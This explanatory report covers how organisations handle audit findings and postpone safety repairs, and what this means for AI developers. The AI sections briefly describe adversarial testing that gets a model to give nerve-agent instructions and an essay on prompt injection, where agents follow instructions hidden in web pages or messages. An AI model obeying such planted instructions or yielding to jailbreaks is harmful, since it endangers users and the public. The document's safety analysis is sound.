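# Postponed repair of known safety hazards: how organisations and AI developers handle internal audit findings

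## Safety findings, repairs and postponement: the basics

Organisations such as chemical plants, refineries, nuclear power stations and landlords of large buildings check for conditions that could hurt people, partly because the law requires it. When a check finds a hazard, one person records it and another decides what to do about it. Often they postpone the repair because it costs money or means stopping work. Postponing is sometimes sensible, but some delays lead to deaths. Companies that train AI models face the same decision when their own tests show that a model does something dangerous, or that a user can get it to.

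### The terms

A hypothetical chemical plant has a tank that holds liquid under pressure. If the pressure climbs too high, the tank can burst. A relief valve on top, held shut by a spring, opens at a set pressure and vents the excess somewhere safe. The valve has rusted over the years and may no longer open.

A hazard is a condition that can cause serious harm if nothing stops it, such as a pressurised tank with no dependable way to vent. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its seriousness. In the guide's example of a wet floor, blocking off the floor makes a slip less likely, while cleaning up the spill removes the hazard. A plant that postpones a repair can at best reduce the risk while the hazard remains.

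The valve itself is a safeguard, meaning equipment, software or a procedure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, has much the same definition, which covers actions as well as devices. An operator who watches the gauge and shuts off the feed is also a safeguard, though a less dependable one than a working valve.

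A safety audit is a planned check, by people who do not run the operation, of whether the organisation knows its hazards and whether its safeguards work. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, requires one at least every three years at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. OSHA (1995) explained in reply to an employer's inquiry that the plant must also promptly document a response to each finding, and document that it has corrected the deficiencies. A plant can easily have the first record without the second. For example, if it responds to a finding about a rusty valve by writing "Replace valve at next shutdown", it has documented a response but has not yet corrected the deficiency.

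A finding is a recorded statement that a hazard exists or that a safeguard is missing or defective. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between the criteria and the actual condition of whatever the auditors are reviewing. For the valve, the criterion is that it opens at its set pressure, the condition is that it stayed shut on the test bench, and the gap is the finding. Findings can also arise without an audit, as when an operator notices rust and reports it in writing.

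The corrective action is the repair or change that addresses the finding, with an owner and a date. For example, the maintenance manager will fit a new valve by 1 March. In the United States, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets similar requirements for actions that follow a hazard analysis, in which a team works through what could go wrong in a process. The employer must document what it will do, complete the actions as soon as possible, write a schedule for them and tell the workers they affect. The rule's paragraph on these actions requires dates, but not a named person responsible for each action.

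Postponement means leaving a known hazard unrepaired after the organisation could have repaired it. For example, if a new valve takes three weeks to arrive and then sits in the storeroom until autumn because nobody wants to stop production, the postponement begins when the valve arrives.

Formal risk acceptance is a recorded decision to tolerate a hazard, made by a named person with the authority to do so. Every organisation accepts some risk. In the IIA's glossary, residual risk is the risk left after managers have done what they intend to do, and risk appetite is the types and amount of risk that an organisation will take on in pursuit of its aims.

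### Who checks and who repairs

The person who writes a finding is usually not the person who can pay for the repair. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes how these roles fit together in its three lines model. Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to Schuett (2023) in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

Operating managers are the first line. They deliver the product, control the budget and the maintenance crew, and are responsible for managing the risks of what they run. In the invented plant, the manager of the tank unit owns the valve. Risk and safety staff are the second line. They supply expertise, monitor how well the managers control risk, and challenge them. A process safety engineer who keeps the list of relief valves and chases overdue inspections is in this line. Internal audit is the third line. It checks whether the whole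 arrangement works and reports to the board of directors as well as to management. Its auditors might pull forty valve records at random and compare them with the valves on site. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

Internal audit gets its independence from the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its funding, and meets the executive without managers present. Safety staff have less protection. The IIA says they are "never fully independent from management", even where their chief has a direct line to the board, because their advice is part of how management decides. So a safety engineer who objects to postponing the valve repair is opposing managers in their own chain of command.

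To stay independent, internal auditors must not make management's decisions, and they decline to vouch for work they are or recently were responsible for. An auditor who chose the repair date for the valve would be auditing his own decision the next year. Internal audit can therefore tell the board that the valve is rusty and that nobody has replaced it, but only managers, or the board acting through them, can order the replacement.

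Schuett points out that outside corporate governance, people also use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit that an organisation carries out on itself. A team of engineers from a sister plant, reporting to the site manager, fits this loose meaning but has none of the access to the board that the strict one implies. A company can therefore truthfully claim regular internal audits even if no finding has ever gone higher than the site manager.

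### Four situations that look alike afterwards

After an accident, people ask whether the company knew. For the rusty valve, that question could have four quite different answers.

The hazard may never have been found, because no inspector took the valve off or because the auditors' sample missed it. In that case, nobody made a decision about the valve, and the fault lies in how the plant looks for hazards.

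An inspector may find rust on a unit and record it in a maintenance database, where a shift supervisor reads the entry. If the supervisor has no budget and no power to stop the unit, and the people who have both never hear about the rust, the organisation knows about it only in the sense that it is recorded in the files.

In knowing postponement, a site manager reads an audit finding, agrees with it, and puts off the repair until next year's shutdown. More inspections would not help, because the manager already has the information and has weighed it against cost and time. Investigators described this pattern at BP's Texas City refinery after the 2005 explosion.

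Finally, an authorised manager may sign a statement that the plant will keep running with the valve as it is, and give reasons. This is risk acceptance. Unlike the other situations, it gives critics a named person and an argument to challenge. Under Britain's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, however, a competent examiner who considers a repair necessary to prevent danger must set a date for it, and the user may not operate the system after that date until the repair is complete, even if a manager has accepted the risk.

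People confuse knowing postponement and acceptance more often than any other pair, because both can leave the same visible problem, such as a rusty valve on a tank that is still running. But a postponed repair still has a date. If that date passes and nobody sets a new one or signs to accept the risk, the hazard becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

### When postponement is reasonable

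According to Louisiana Law Blog, a law firm's site, OSHA once proposed requiring employers to correct equipment deficiencies "before further use", which would have forbidden any postponement. Commenters objected that this would force a shutdown for every deficiency. The final rule keeps that option but also lets employers make the correction later, "in a safe and timely manner", if they take the necessary steps to assure safe operation in the meantime. Such steps are interim measures, meaning temporary protections used until the repair is made.

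The British regulations give employers less freedom to postpone repairs, because the examiner sets the repair date. Each examination can be postponed once, provided the examiner agrees in writing, the delay does not give rise to danger, and the authorities are notified beforehand. The regulations contain no similar provision for postponing the repair date. A separate regulation, *Action in case of imminent danger*, requires an examiner who sees such danger to report it in writing at once and specify the repairs or changes needed. An in-house examiner should be independent of those who operate the plant and have the authority to stop the equipment, according to *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*, a guidance page from HSE, the British safety regulator.

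Both systems assume that some repairs will wait. This is reasonable because money and skilled people are limited, and the worst hazards should get them first. Suppose the plant has one repair crew, and a corroded chlorine pipe across the site will probably fail within the year. The relief valve is needed only if the tank's pressure gets out of control, which the engineers expect about once in a hundred years, so the crew should fix the pipe first. If the valve repair waits eight weeks, the chance that the valve will be needed in that time is about 1 in 650.

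A reasonable delay can become unreasonable if nobody sets an end date. With the same invented figures, the chance grows to nearly 1 in 10 if the valve is still there after ten years, although no one decided to take a risk that large. An interim measure can lower the risk during the delay. If running the tank at lower pressure makes a dangerous surge ten times rarer, the eight-week figure falls to about 1 in 6,500.

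A postponement is improper if it lacks an end date, an interim measure or an owner. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for ordering parts or noticing that the date has passed. The interim measure must also work. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in 1984, several safeguards that might have limited the gas release were out of service.

### The same stages at an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models; Schuett's examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies also produce model-behaviour findings, which are findings that one of their models does, or can be led to do, something dangerous. Some come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Others come from monitoring how customers use the model, from staff who notice something odd, and from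 adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards.

The auditors' comparison also applies to AI models. A developer's criterion might be that its model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent. If a tester finds a disguised request that gets the instructions in 3 of 100 attempts, that gap is a finding, and it needs an owner and a date just as the valve does.

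The developer can retrain the model so that the disguised request no longer works, add a classifier (a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous material), restrict access to vetted customers, or delay the release. Retraining uses compute (time on expensive chips) and engineers who would otherwise be building the next model. It can also make the model less useful if the model starts refusing harmless chemistry questions, and a classifier that blocks too much does similar damage. Delay reduces the company's lead over competitors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a month-long repair takes up more than a quarter of that interval.

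Withholding a model from the public is also a less complete repair than shutting down and emptying a chemical tank, because the hazard remains if the developer keeps using the model internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine this internal use because models the public never sees can still cause harm. American chemical plants work with a three-year audit interval, but the same paper warns that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it.

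The largest difference is in the repair. A plant can usually replace a faulty relief valve, test the new one on a bench and expect it to work, but nobody knows a reliable repair for some model behaviour. Gomez and colleagues note that classifiers and trained refusals miss a measurable share of cases, and that confidence in them declines as attackers invent new techniques. If a classifier lets through only 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and people make 100,000 of them, 100 still succeed. These controls also don't protect the model against theft. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go undetected, so the developer may not know everything it has to repair.

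The record has to distinguish "postponed" from "not yet possible", because postponement runs from the date on which the repair could have happened, and a finding with no known repair has no such date. A developer that describes an affordable retraining run as an unsolved research problem is hiding a decision about money. The opposite error is to promise the board a fix by March when nobody knows how to fix the problem, so the date has no basis. Many findings will be a mixture. If retraining would reduce the nerve-agent failures from 3 in 100 to 1 in 200, and no known method would eliminate them, then that reduction can be postponed, but eliminating the remaining failures is not yet possible.

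When a repair is not yet possible, the developer can still restrict the model, monitor its use more closely or switch it off. If it does none of these, somebody has accepted the risk, and the record should include that person's name.

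## Why organisations postpone repairs they know they need

Money is part of the reason a manager knowingly leaves a rusty relief valve in place until next year's shutdown. But managers also postpone repairs at plants that make plenty of money, and some keep postponing them after the delay has started to cost more than the repair would have.

### The saving is certain and the harm is not

Stopping the tank unit to replace the valve costs a known sum from this year's budget. Leaving the valve alone exposes the plant to a pressure surge that its engineers expect about once in a hundred years. A manager who stays three years and never replaces the valve has roughly a 97% chance of moving on before a surge happens. If the tank bursts, most of the people injured will be operators and neighbours.

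Cohn and Wardlaw point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, that the benefits arrive slowly, and that serious accidents are too rare for a manager to prove to investors what the spending achieved. A company short of cash may therefore turn down a safety improvement that would eventually pay for itself.

One study matched US government injury records with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces to see whether injuries rose with debt. The sample had 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. The main estimate used workplaces that appeared more than once and compared each one with itself in other years, so it did not compare factories with offices. When a parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 cents per dollar of assets), the injury rate in the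 following year was higher by 5.6% of its average. The average workplace had about four injuries a year per 100 employees, so this is roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 people. For injuries serious enough to require a day off work, the increase was 6.5%.

Companies that borrow more may also differ in other ways, and Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. So they looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

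- In 2004 a change in US tax law let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- From August 2007 credit markets seized up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due soon afterwards.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

Each test compared injuries at affected workplaces with injuries at unaffected ones. Injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, by between 8% and 12% of the average for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. All three tests have weaknesses. In the credit-crisis test, the two groups of workplaces were in different industries and already had different injury trends, and the oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. However, the tests have different weaknesses and hardly overlap in the companies affected, so it is unlikely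 that all three are wrong in the same direction.

An older study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. A later working paper, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), supports their view. It finds that when a company breaks a condition of a loan, which gives the lender more say over how the company operates, the resulting pressure to cut costs makes its workplaces less safe.

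### Pressure from investors

Companies with enough cash can still be under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. In 2004 eBay missed analysts' forecast of its quarterly earnings by one cent and its share price fell 22%. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that these companies manipulate their earnings more often than those that beat it comfortably. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the study used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast and 3.69 at the rest. The researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee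 Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts the difference at roughly 12%.

Injuries at these companies were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. They were also more common where each employee was producing more. So the extra injuries probably come partly from neglected safeguards and partly from people working faster or longer. The study can't separate the two causes precisely because the companies' accounts don't list safety spending on its own line.

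The same study has the best evidence that it matters who pays for the harm. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raise an employer's insurance costs by more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose through a poor safety record. It was also weaker in industries with strong unions. Managers seem to take more care when they can foresee that an injury will have bad consequences for them.

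Injuries cost companies money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the loss at about $99,000 in company value per injury, though they advise readers to take that number "with a grain of salt". If it is even roughly right, a manager who saves money on safety may also be costing shareholders money, but later and where nobody will connect the loss with the decision.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review lists a 2023 article that found injury rates 10% higher at companies whose shares short sellers were betting against, and a 2022 article that found US companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings target. By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, with a stronger effect where internal governance is weak. One possible explanation is that being close to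 a target tempts managers to cut corners, while questions from more analysts make the consequences harder to hide.

### More money can make it worse

Richer organisations may not repair things sooner. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but each hour of production is also worth more, so stopping to repair something costs more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term swings in metal prices to test which effect is stronger in American metal mines.

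Rises in the price of a mine's output substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules, so the value of lost production mattered more than the extra cash. Injuries fell when events brought a mine more cash without making its output more valuable. A later version of the paper, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), keeps both conclusions.

This fits with Cohn and Wardlaw's result, since the tax change and credit crisis they studied mainly altered how much cash companies had. The relief valve repair can be postponed in a slump because the plant can't afford the valve, or in a boom because managers are unwilling to stop the tank, even though the plant can easily afford the valve.

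### Small economies that add up

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen considered what happens when everyone in an organisation is under the same pressure, rather than one manager with one budget. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the people in a workplace as moving around inside a space with three edges. The edges are the point where the business fails financially, the most work people will bear, and the limit of safe operation.

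Managers try to avoid financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff try to avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both push work towards the limit of what is safe. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Under steady pressure from cost and effort, this variation becomes a drift towards danger that nobody has to choose, because it only takes people repeatedly preferring the slightly cheaper or easier option.

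Rasmussen argues that an organisation can reach the edge of safe operation without anyone noticing because hazardous plants have several layers of safeguards, and losing one usually has no visible effect. If the high-pressure alarm on the tank is broken, the tank still works. Whether one person can safely postpone a repair also depends on what others have done. An engineer who knows that the relief valve is rusty may think it can wait because the operators have an alarm. The instrument technician may leave the alarm for next week because the tank has a relief valve. Both decisions are reasonable given what each person believes, but together they leave the tank without a dependable alarm or relief valve.

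His main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He maps the decisions that contributed to the accident, including some by the shipyard, the cargo and passenger managers, and the people who set the timetable. Most of these people were simply trying to do their own jobs efficiently. He argues that if the final mistake hadn't happened, some other ordinary variation would probably have set off the accident later.

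The Bhopal gas leak of 1984 fits the same description. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Bhopal* describes a plant that was losing money, had cut its staff and maintenance budgets, and was on its last production run before closing for good. The plant had shut down the refrigeration that kept the toxic liquid cold because the pump seals leaked, and had taken the flare, which burns escaping gas, out of service because of a corroded pipe. The tank was about 70% full, although the procedure allowed less than 50%. The article's author suspects that different people made these decisions at different times, and that possibly no single person knew all the safeguards were out of service. He once worked for Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, and believes that a worker deliberately let water into the tank. Others dispute this, but the state of the safeguards matters either way.

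Rasmussen thought safety campaigns counter the drift only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible, so that people know how close they are to it. His model is more useful as a description than as a forecast, because it doesn't give the speed of the drift or a way to measure how far a particular plant has moved. He supports it mainly with court reports and investigations from major accidents.

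### When nothing goes wrong

In Rasmussen's model, people move towards a fixed limit of safety. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a case in which the people involved also changed their idea of where the limit was. The book is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but engineers found damage on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that the joint had enough margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They found more damage after later flights, some of it worse. Each time, engineers and managers found reasons to consider it acceptable, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment.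 On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold could stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them. By then, NASA had been flying despite the ring damage for years, and a redesign of the joint was already in progress.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from their original standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. She concluded that most of the managers had followed the rules, held the required reviews and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. This is more worrying than deliberate wrongdoing because it can happen among honest people who follow procedure.

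A plant's rule might require a valve to be inspected at least every twelve months. One year the shutdown for inspection is late, the valve goes fifteen months without one, and the inspector finds it working. Next time, staff accept fifteen months with little discussion and consider eighteen, because fifteen caused no trouble. But if the plant needs the valve only once in a hundred years, another year without trouble gives almost no evidence of whether it would open.

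One case can't establish how common this is, but psychologists can test part of the explanation. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on near misses, events that could have ended badly but didn't because of luck. In one experiment, people judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed, though the lucky and failed managers had made the same decisions. In another, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who had heard about earlier near misses chose to drive on more often than those who hadn't. The participants included students and NASA staff.

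In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they understand it. They relax if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, but become more careful if they see it as one that almost happened. The decisions were hypothetical, with nobody's job or life at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly near misses affect decisions in a real plant. They do make it harder to argue that NASA's managers were unusual.

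### How postponed maintenance uses up the time for maintenance

Organisations often continue to neglect equipment even after expensive breakdowns that cheaper maintenance could have prevented. Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked.

Suppose head office cuts a chemical plant's maintenance budget. The plant can't run without its main pumps, so the mechanics still have to fix those when they break. The maintenance manager therefore saves on work that can wait, such as inspections, planned overhauls and training. At first the cut seems to work, because output goes up and costs go down. The equipment no longer stops for planned work, and it hasn't had time to wear out.

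After some months, the equipment starts to fail more often. The manager moves mechanics from planned work to emergency repairs, so more machines miss their overhauls and later break too. Output falls, and operators who are behind on their orders become less willing to stop a working machine for maintenance. Emergency repairs also cost more than planned ones because of overtime and rushed parts deliveries. The plant ends up spending more on maintenance than before and getting less for it. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

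In 1991, the chemical company DuPont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time.

The trap is hard to leave because things get worse before they get better. Mechanics must do the planned work while still repairing breakdowns, and the planned work requires switching off machines that are running. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of an improvement programme. A manager who didn't expect this would probably have cancelled the programme. The managers at Lima carried on because they had played a simulation game in which the same thing happened. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

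Managers in the trap tend to learn the wrong lesson. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who thinks his staff are slacking and pushes them for the equivalent of six more hours of work a week. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by quietly skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that they had been lazy. When equipment fails a year later, he has no reason to connect the failure with the pressure he applied, so he pushes the staff harder.

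The reward system makes this worse. The engineer who gets a broken production line running overnight gets noticed and promoted. An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that nobody gets credit for fixing a problem that never happened, and they used the remark as the title of their paper.

The Lima refinery was burning off butane that it could have kept. A team fixed this in two weeks for $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about the waste for eight years and knew how to stop it, and most of the equipment they needed was already there. But they had come to believe that there was never any time for that sort of work. Cost alone doesn't explain every postponement, because this repair would have paid for itself in less than two days.

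The best numerical evidence for the trap comes from DuPont. At plants that joined its maintenance programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that didn't join they rose by 7%. Pump reliability also improved more than twice as fast at the plants that joined. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so those that joined may already have had keener managers. *The Capability Trap* extends the idea beyond manufacturing, to American health care and the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

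### A backlog in numbers

The health service in England is one of the few organisations that publish what they have postponed. Every year NHS England collects estimates of the cost of bringing hospital buildings and equipment back to an acceptable condition. For 2023/24 the total was £13.8 billion, up from £11.6 billion a year earlier. About £2.7 billion was for high-risk repairs, which hospitals must address urgently to prevent catastrophic failure, major disruption to clinical services or serious injury.

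These hospitals have identified the defects, rated them and priced the repairs, so the delay isn't due to a failure to look. The figure measures the cost of repairs rather than the number of hazards, so it rises with building costs. It also doesn't distinguish repairs that are waiting behind a good temporary safeguard from those that everybody has given up on. Still, it is evidence that postponement doesn't only happen at badly run chemical plants.

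### The problem of studying only disasters

Much of this evidence comes from accident investigations, which leave out the places where postponing a repair did no harm. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a valve overdue for repair and one plant explodes. Investigators will find the overdue valve, and they may be right that repairing it would have prevented the explosion. But they won't visit the other 999 plants, where managers made the same decision and nothing happened. Anyone who reads only accident reports will conclude that postponing repairs leads to disaster, though in this example it did so once in 1,000 cases. Hindsight also makes the warning that mattered look obvious, when at the time it was one of several hundred.

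This objection applies to Rasmussen, Vaughan and the accounts of Bhopal, though all of them are still useful. Vaughan followed the decisions about the O-rings through years of successful flights, and she can show how a group of competent people came to accept the damage. She can't show how many other groups accepted similar risks and were right to do so.

The financial studies avoid the problem because their samples include workplaces with no injuries, which make up almost 30% of Cohn and Wardlaw's yearly records. The mining study covers a whole industry, not just mines that had disasters, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments don't depend on accidents. Repenning and Sterman chose companies because they had tried to improve, so disasters didn't bias their sample, but they present DuPont and Lima because the programmes there worked.

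The studies that avoid the objection count injuries, mostly sprains, falls and cuts, rather than overdue repairs. A plant can have few such injuries while its relief valves rust. The mining study comes closest to measuring overdue repairs, since it includes breaches of safety rules. So there is good evidence that financial pressure makes ordinary work more dangerous, and detailed evidence that postponed repairs contributed to particular disasters. It is plausible that financial pressure also makes managers postpone the repairs that prevent disasters, but there is much less evidence for this.

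### What competition adds for AI developers

There is even less evidence about companies that train AI models, because nobody keeps anything like the injury records Cohn and Wardlaw used. The mechanisms would be much the same, though, and competition should strengthen several of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to spend less time and money on managing risk. Some OpenAI staff have publicly said similar things about their employer.

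The mining study is probably the most relevant of those above. A leading AI developer in a boom resembles a mine when the price of metal is high. It may have plenty of money for a repair, but delaying a new model by a month costs more than it would in a quiet market, and customers may switch to a competitor in the meantime. If that comparison holds, growing revenue won't by itself make developers fix their models sooner.

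Competition can also change the standard a developer tries to meet. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included first confirming that the risks had really changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that one company prevents less harm by holding back if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But if every developer has a similar clause and points to the others to justify using it, standards could fall across the industry even though no company wanted them to.

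The security researcher Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on a person's behalf, for example by reading email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a message, and the agent may follow them. Developers know about this weakness and have no complete repair for it. Rehberger argues that companies keep giving agents more access anyway, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof that the system is secure. This is the same error as treating safe shuttle landings as proof of safety. But unlike the cold that affected the shuttle's joints, attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, and they can all start using a new technique in the same week.

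Rehberger's essay argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often developers relax a standard after a quiet period, which outsiders would struggle to do. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely allows anyone to judge whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential material. The lack of public information also weakens the incentive to repair. A developer that delays a release to fix a dangerous behaviour loses time, and its competitors can see the delay, but customers and investors have little way of telling its model from one whose developer left the same problem alone.

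## Writing and rating a finding

Managers usually decide what to do about a hazard based on a written finding, often without having seen the equipment. If the finding is vague, they may postpone the repair without realising how dangerous the hazard is, or close the finding without repairing anything.

### What a usable finding contains

Suppose an inspector at the invented chemical plant writes this about the rusty relief valve:

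> Relief valve maintenance on the tank unit needs improvement. Priority: medium.

A manager can't tell from this which valve is faulty, what could happen or how soon. He could rewrite the maintenance procedure, mark the finding complete and leave the rusty valve on the tank. The inspector could instead have written:

> Relief valve RV-4 should open at 10 bar. When I tested it on the bench on 12 February, it was still shut at 13 bar. If the pressure in the tank gets out of control, the tank could burst and kill the operators beside it, usually two people. The only other safeguard is a high-pressure alarm, and I found no record of anyone testing it since 2023. I recommend fitting a new valve by 1 March and keeping the tank below 6 bar until then. This finding should stay open until an inspector from outside the unit has seen the new valve open between 9.7 and 10.3 bar and has checked that nothing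 blocks the pipe leading to it.

The second version states the condition, the harm it could lead to, the missing safeguard, the evidence, the urgency and what would count as a repair. A manager who doubts the result can repeat the test. The note about the alarm raises the urgency, because a faulty valve is more dangerous if the alarm may not work either. The last sentence prevents anyone from closing the finding with a new procedure or a purchase order.

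The inspector should also record how much he checked. If the plant has 40 relief valves and he tested eight at random and found two that stuck, then about ten valves across the plant probably stick. If the finding mentions only the two faulty valves, the plant will replace those two and leave the other sticking valves in service.

An auditor should keep what he saw separate from what he suspects. He may think a valve rusted because the plant bought a cheap model, but he hasn't tested that. If he puts the guess in the same sentence as the test result, a manager who can disprove the guess may dismiss the whole finding.

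### The risk matrix

Most plants have more findings than they can deal with at once, so they rate them. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The rater chooses a likelihood band and a severity band, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Organisations often colour the cells green, yellow and red.

For example, a plant might score its bands from 1 to 3 and multiply the two scores:

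- Likelihood scores 1 if the accident has less than a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a year, 2 if the chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and 3 if it is higher.
- Severity scores 1 if the accident would injure one person, 2 if it would injure two to ten people, and 3 if it would injure more.

Here is how the plant would rate two invented hazards:

| Hazard | Chance per year | People injured | Matrix score | Average injuries per year |
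|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipe | 1 in 80 | 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.15 |
| Acid hose | 1 in 12 | 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.75 |

The matrix ranks the gas pipe first, although the acid hose would injure five times as many people on average. The hose is more than six times as likely to fail. Even if one large accident is worse than several small ones, the ranking is right only if an accident that injures 12 people is more than six times as bad as one that injures nine.

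The matrix can also give the same score to very different hazards. An accident with a 1 in 95 chance of injuring two people scores 4, and so does one with a 1 in 11 chance of injuring ten, even though the expected number of injuries is about 43 times as high.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, examined these faults mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The faults arise because a matrix treats all values within a band as the same, so narrower bands reduce the errors but can't remove them. He concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

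Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the likelier accidents are the milder ones, which is common in practice. Suppose the plant measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5, which gives a matrix of four cells, and that the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales falls in the lowest cell, and its risk is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a higher rating because its likelihood is above 0.5, but its risk is only 0.09. In this example every hazard with the lowest rating is a larger risk than every hazard with a higher one, so the plant would rank its hazards more accurately at random.

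Many organisations colour the risk matrix cell for rare catastrophes red so that nobody ignores them. But the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero, so the red cell includes catastrophes that are almost impossible, and some of these are smaller risks than hazards the matrix colours green.

People also rate findings one at a time, so a rusty valve and a broken alarm can both be rated green because each rater assumes the other safeguard works.

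Still, a matrix is quick, and people can use it with only a rough idea of the likelihood. It is reasonable for separating a dripping tap from a corroded chlorine pipe, but much less reliable for choosing between two serious hazards, which is when the choice matters most. The rater should therefore write the estimates beside the colour so that anyone can multiply them or disagree with one of them.

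### What safety audits record

A well-written finding doesn't help if it addresses the wrong problem. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied audit reports and the resulting corrective actions, and found that the actions mostly dealt with paperwork rather than hazards. Peter Bateman of *Safeguard*, a New Zealand workplace safety magazine, summarised Hutchinson's research as showing that the audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and were more a source of comfort than a way to identify serious problems.

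In the 1990s Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described a likely reason why auditors focus on records. An organisation that has to prove to outsiders that it is in control needs something an auditor can check, so it writes its work down as standard tasks with records, and the auditor checks the records. An auditor can confirm in a minute that a form has a signature, but finding out whether a valve opens means taking it off its tank. An auditor with two days on site and a list of 100 questions will give most of their attention to the forms.

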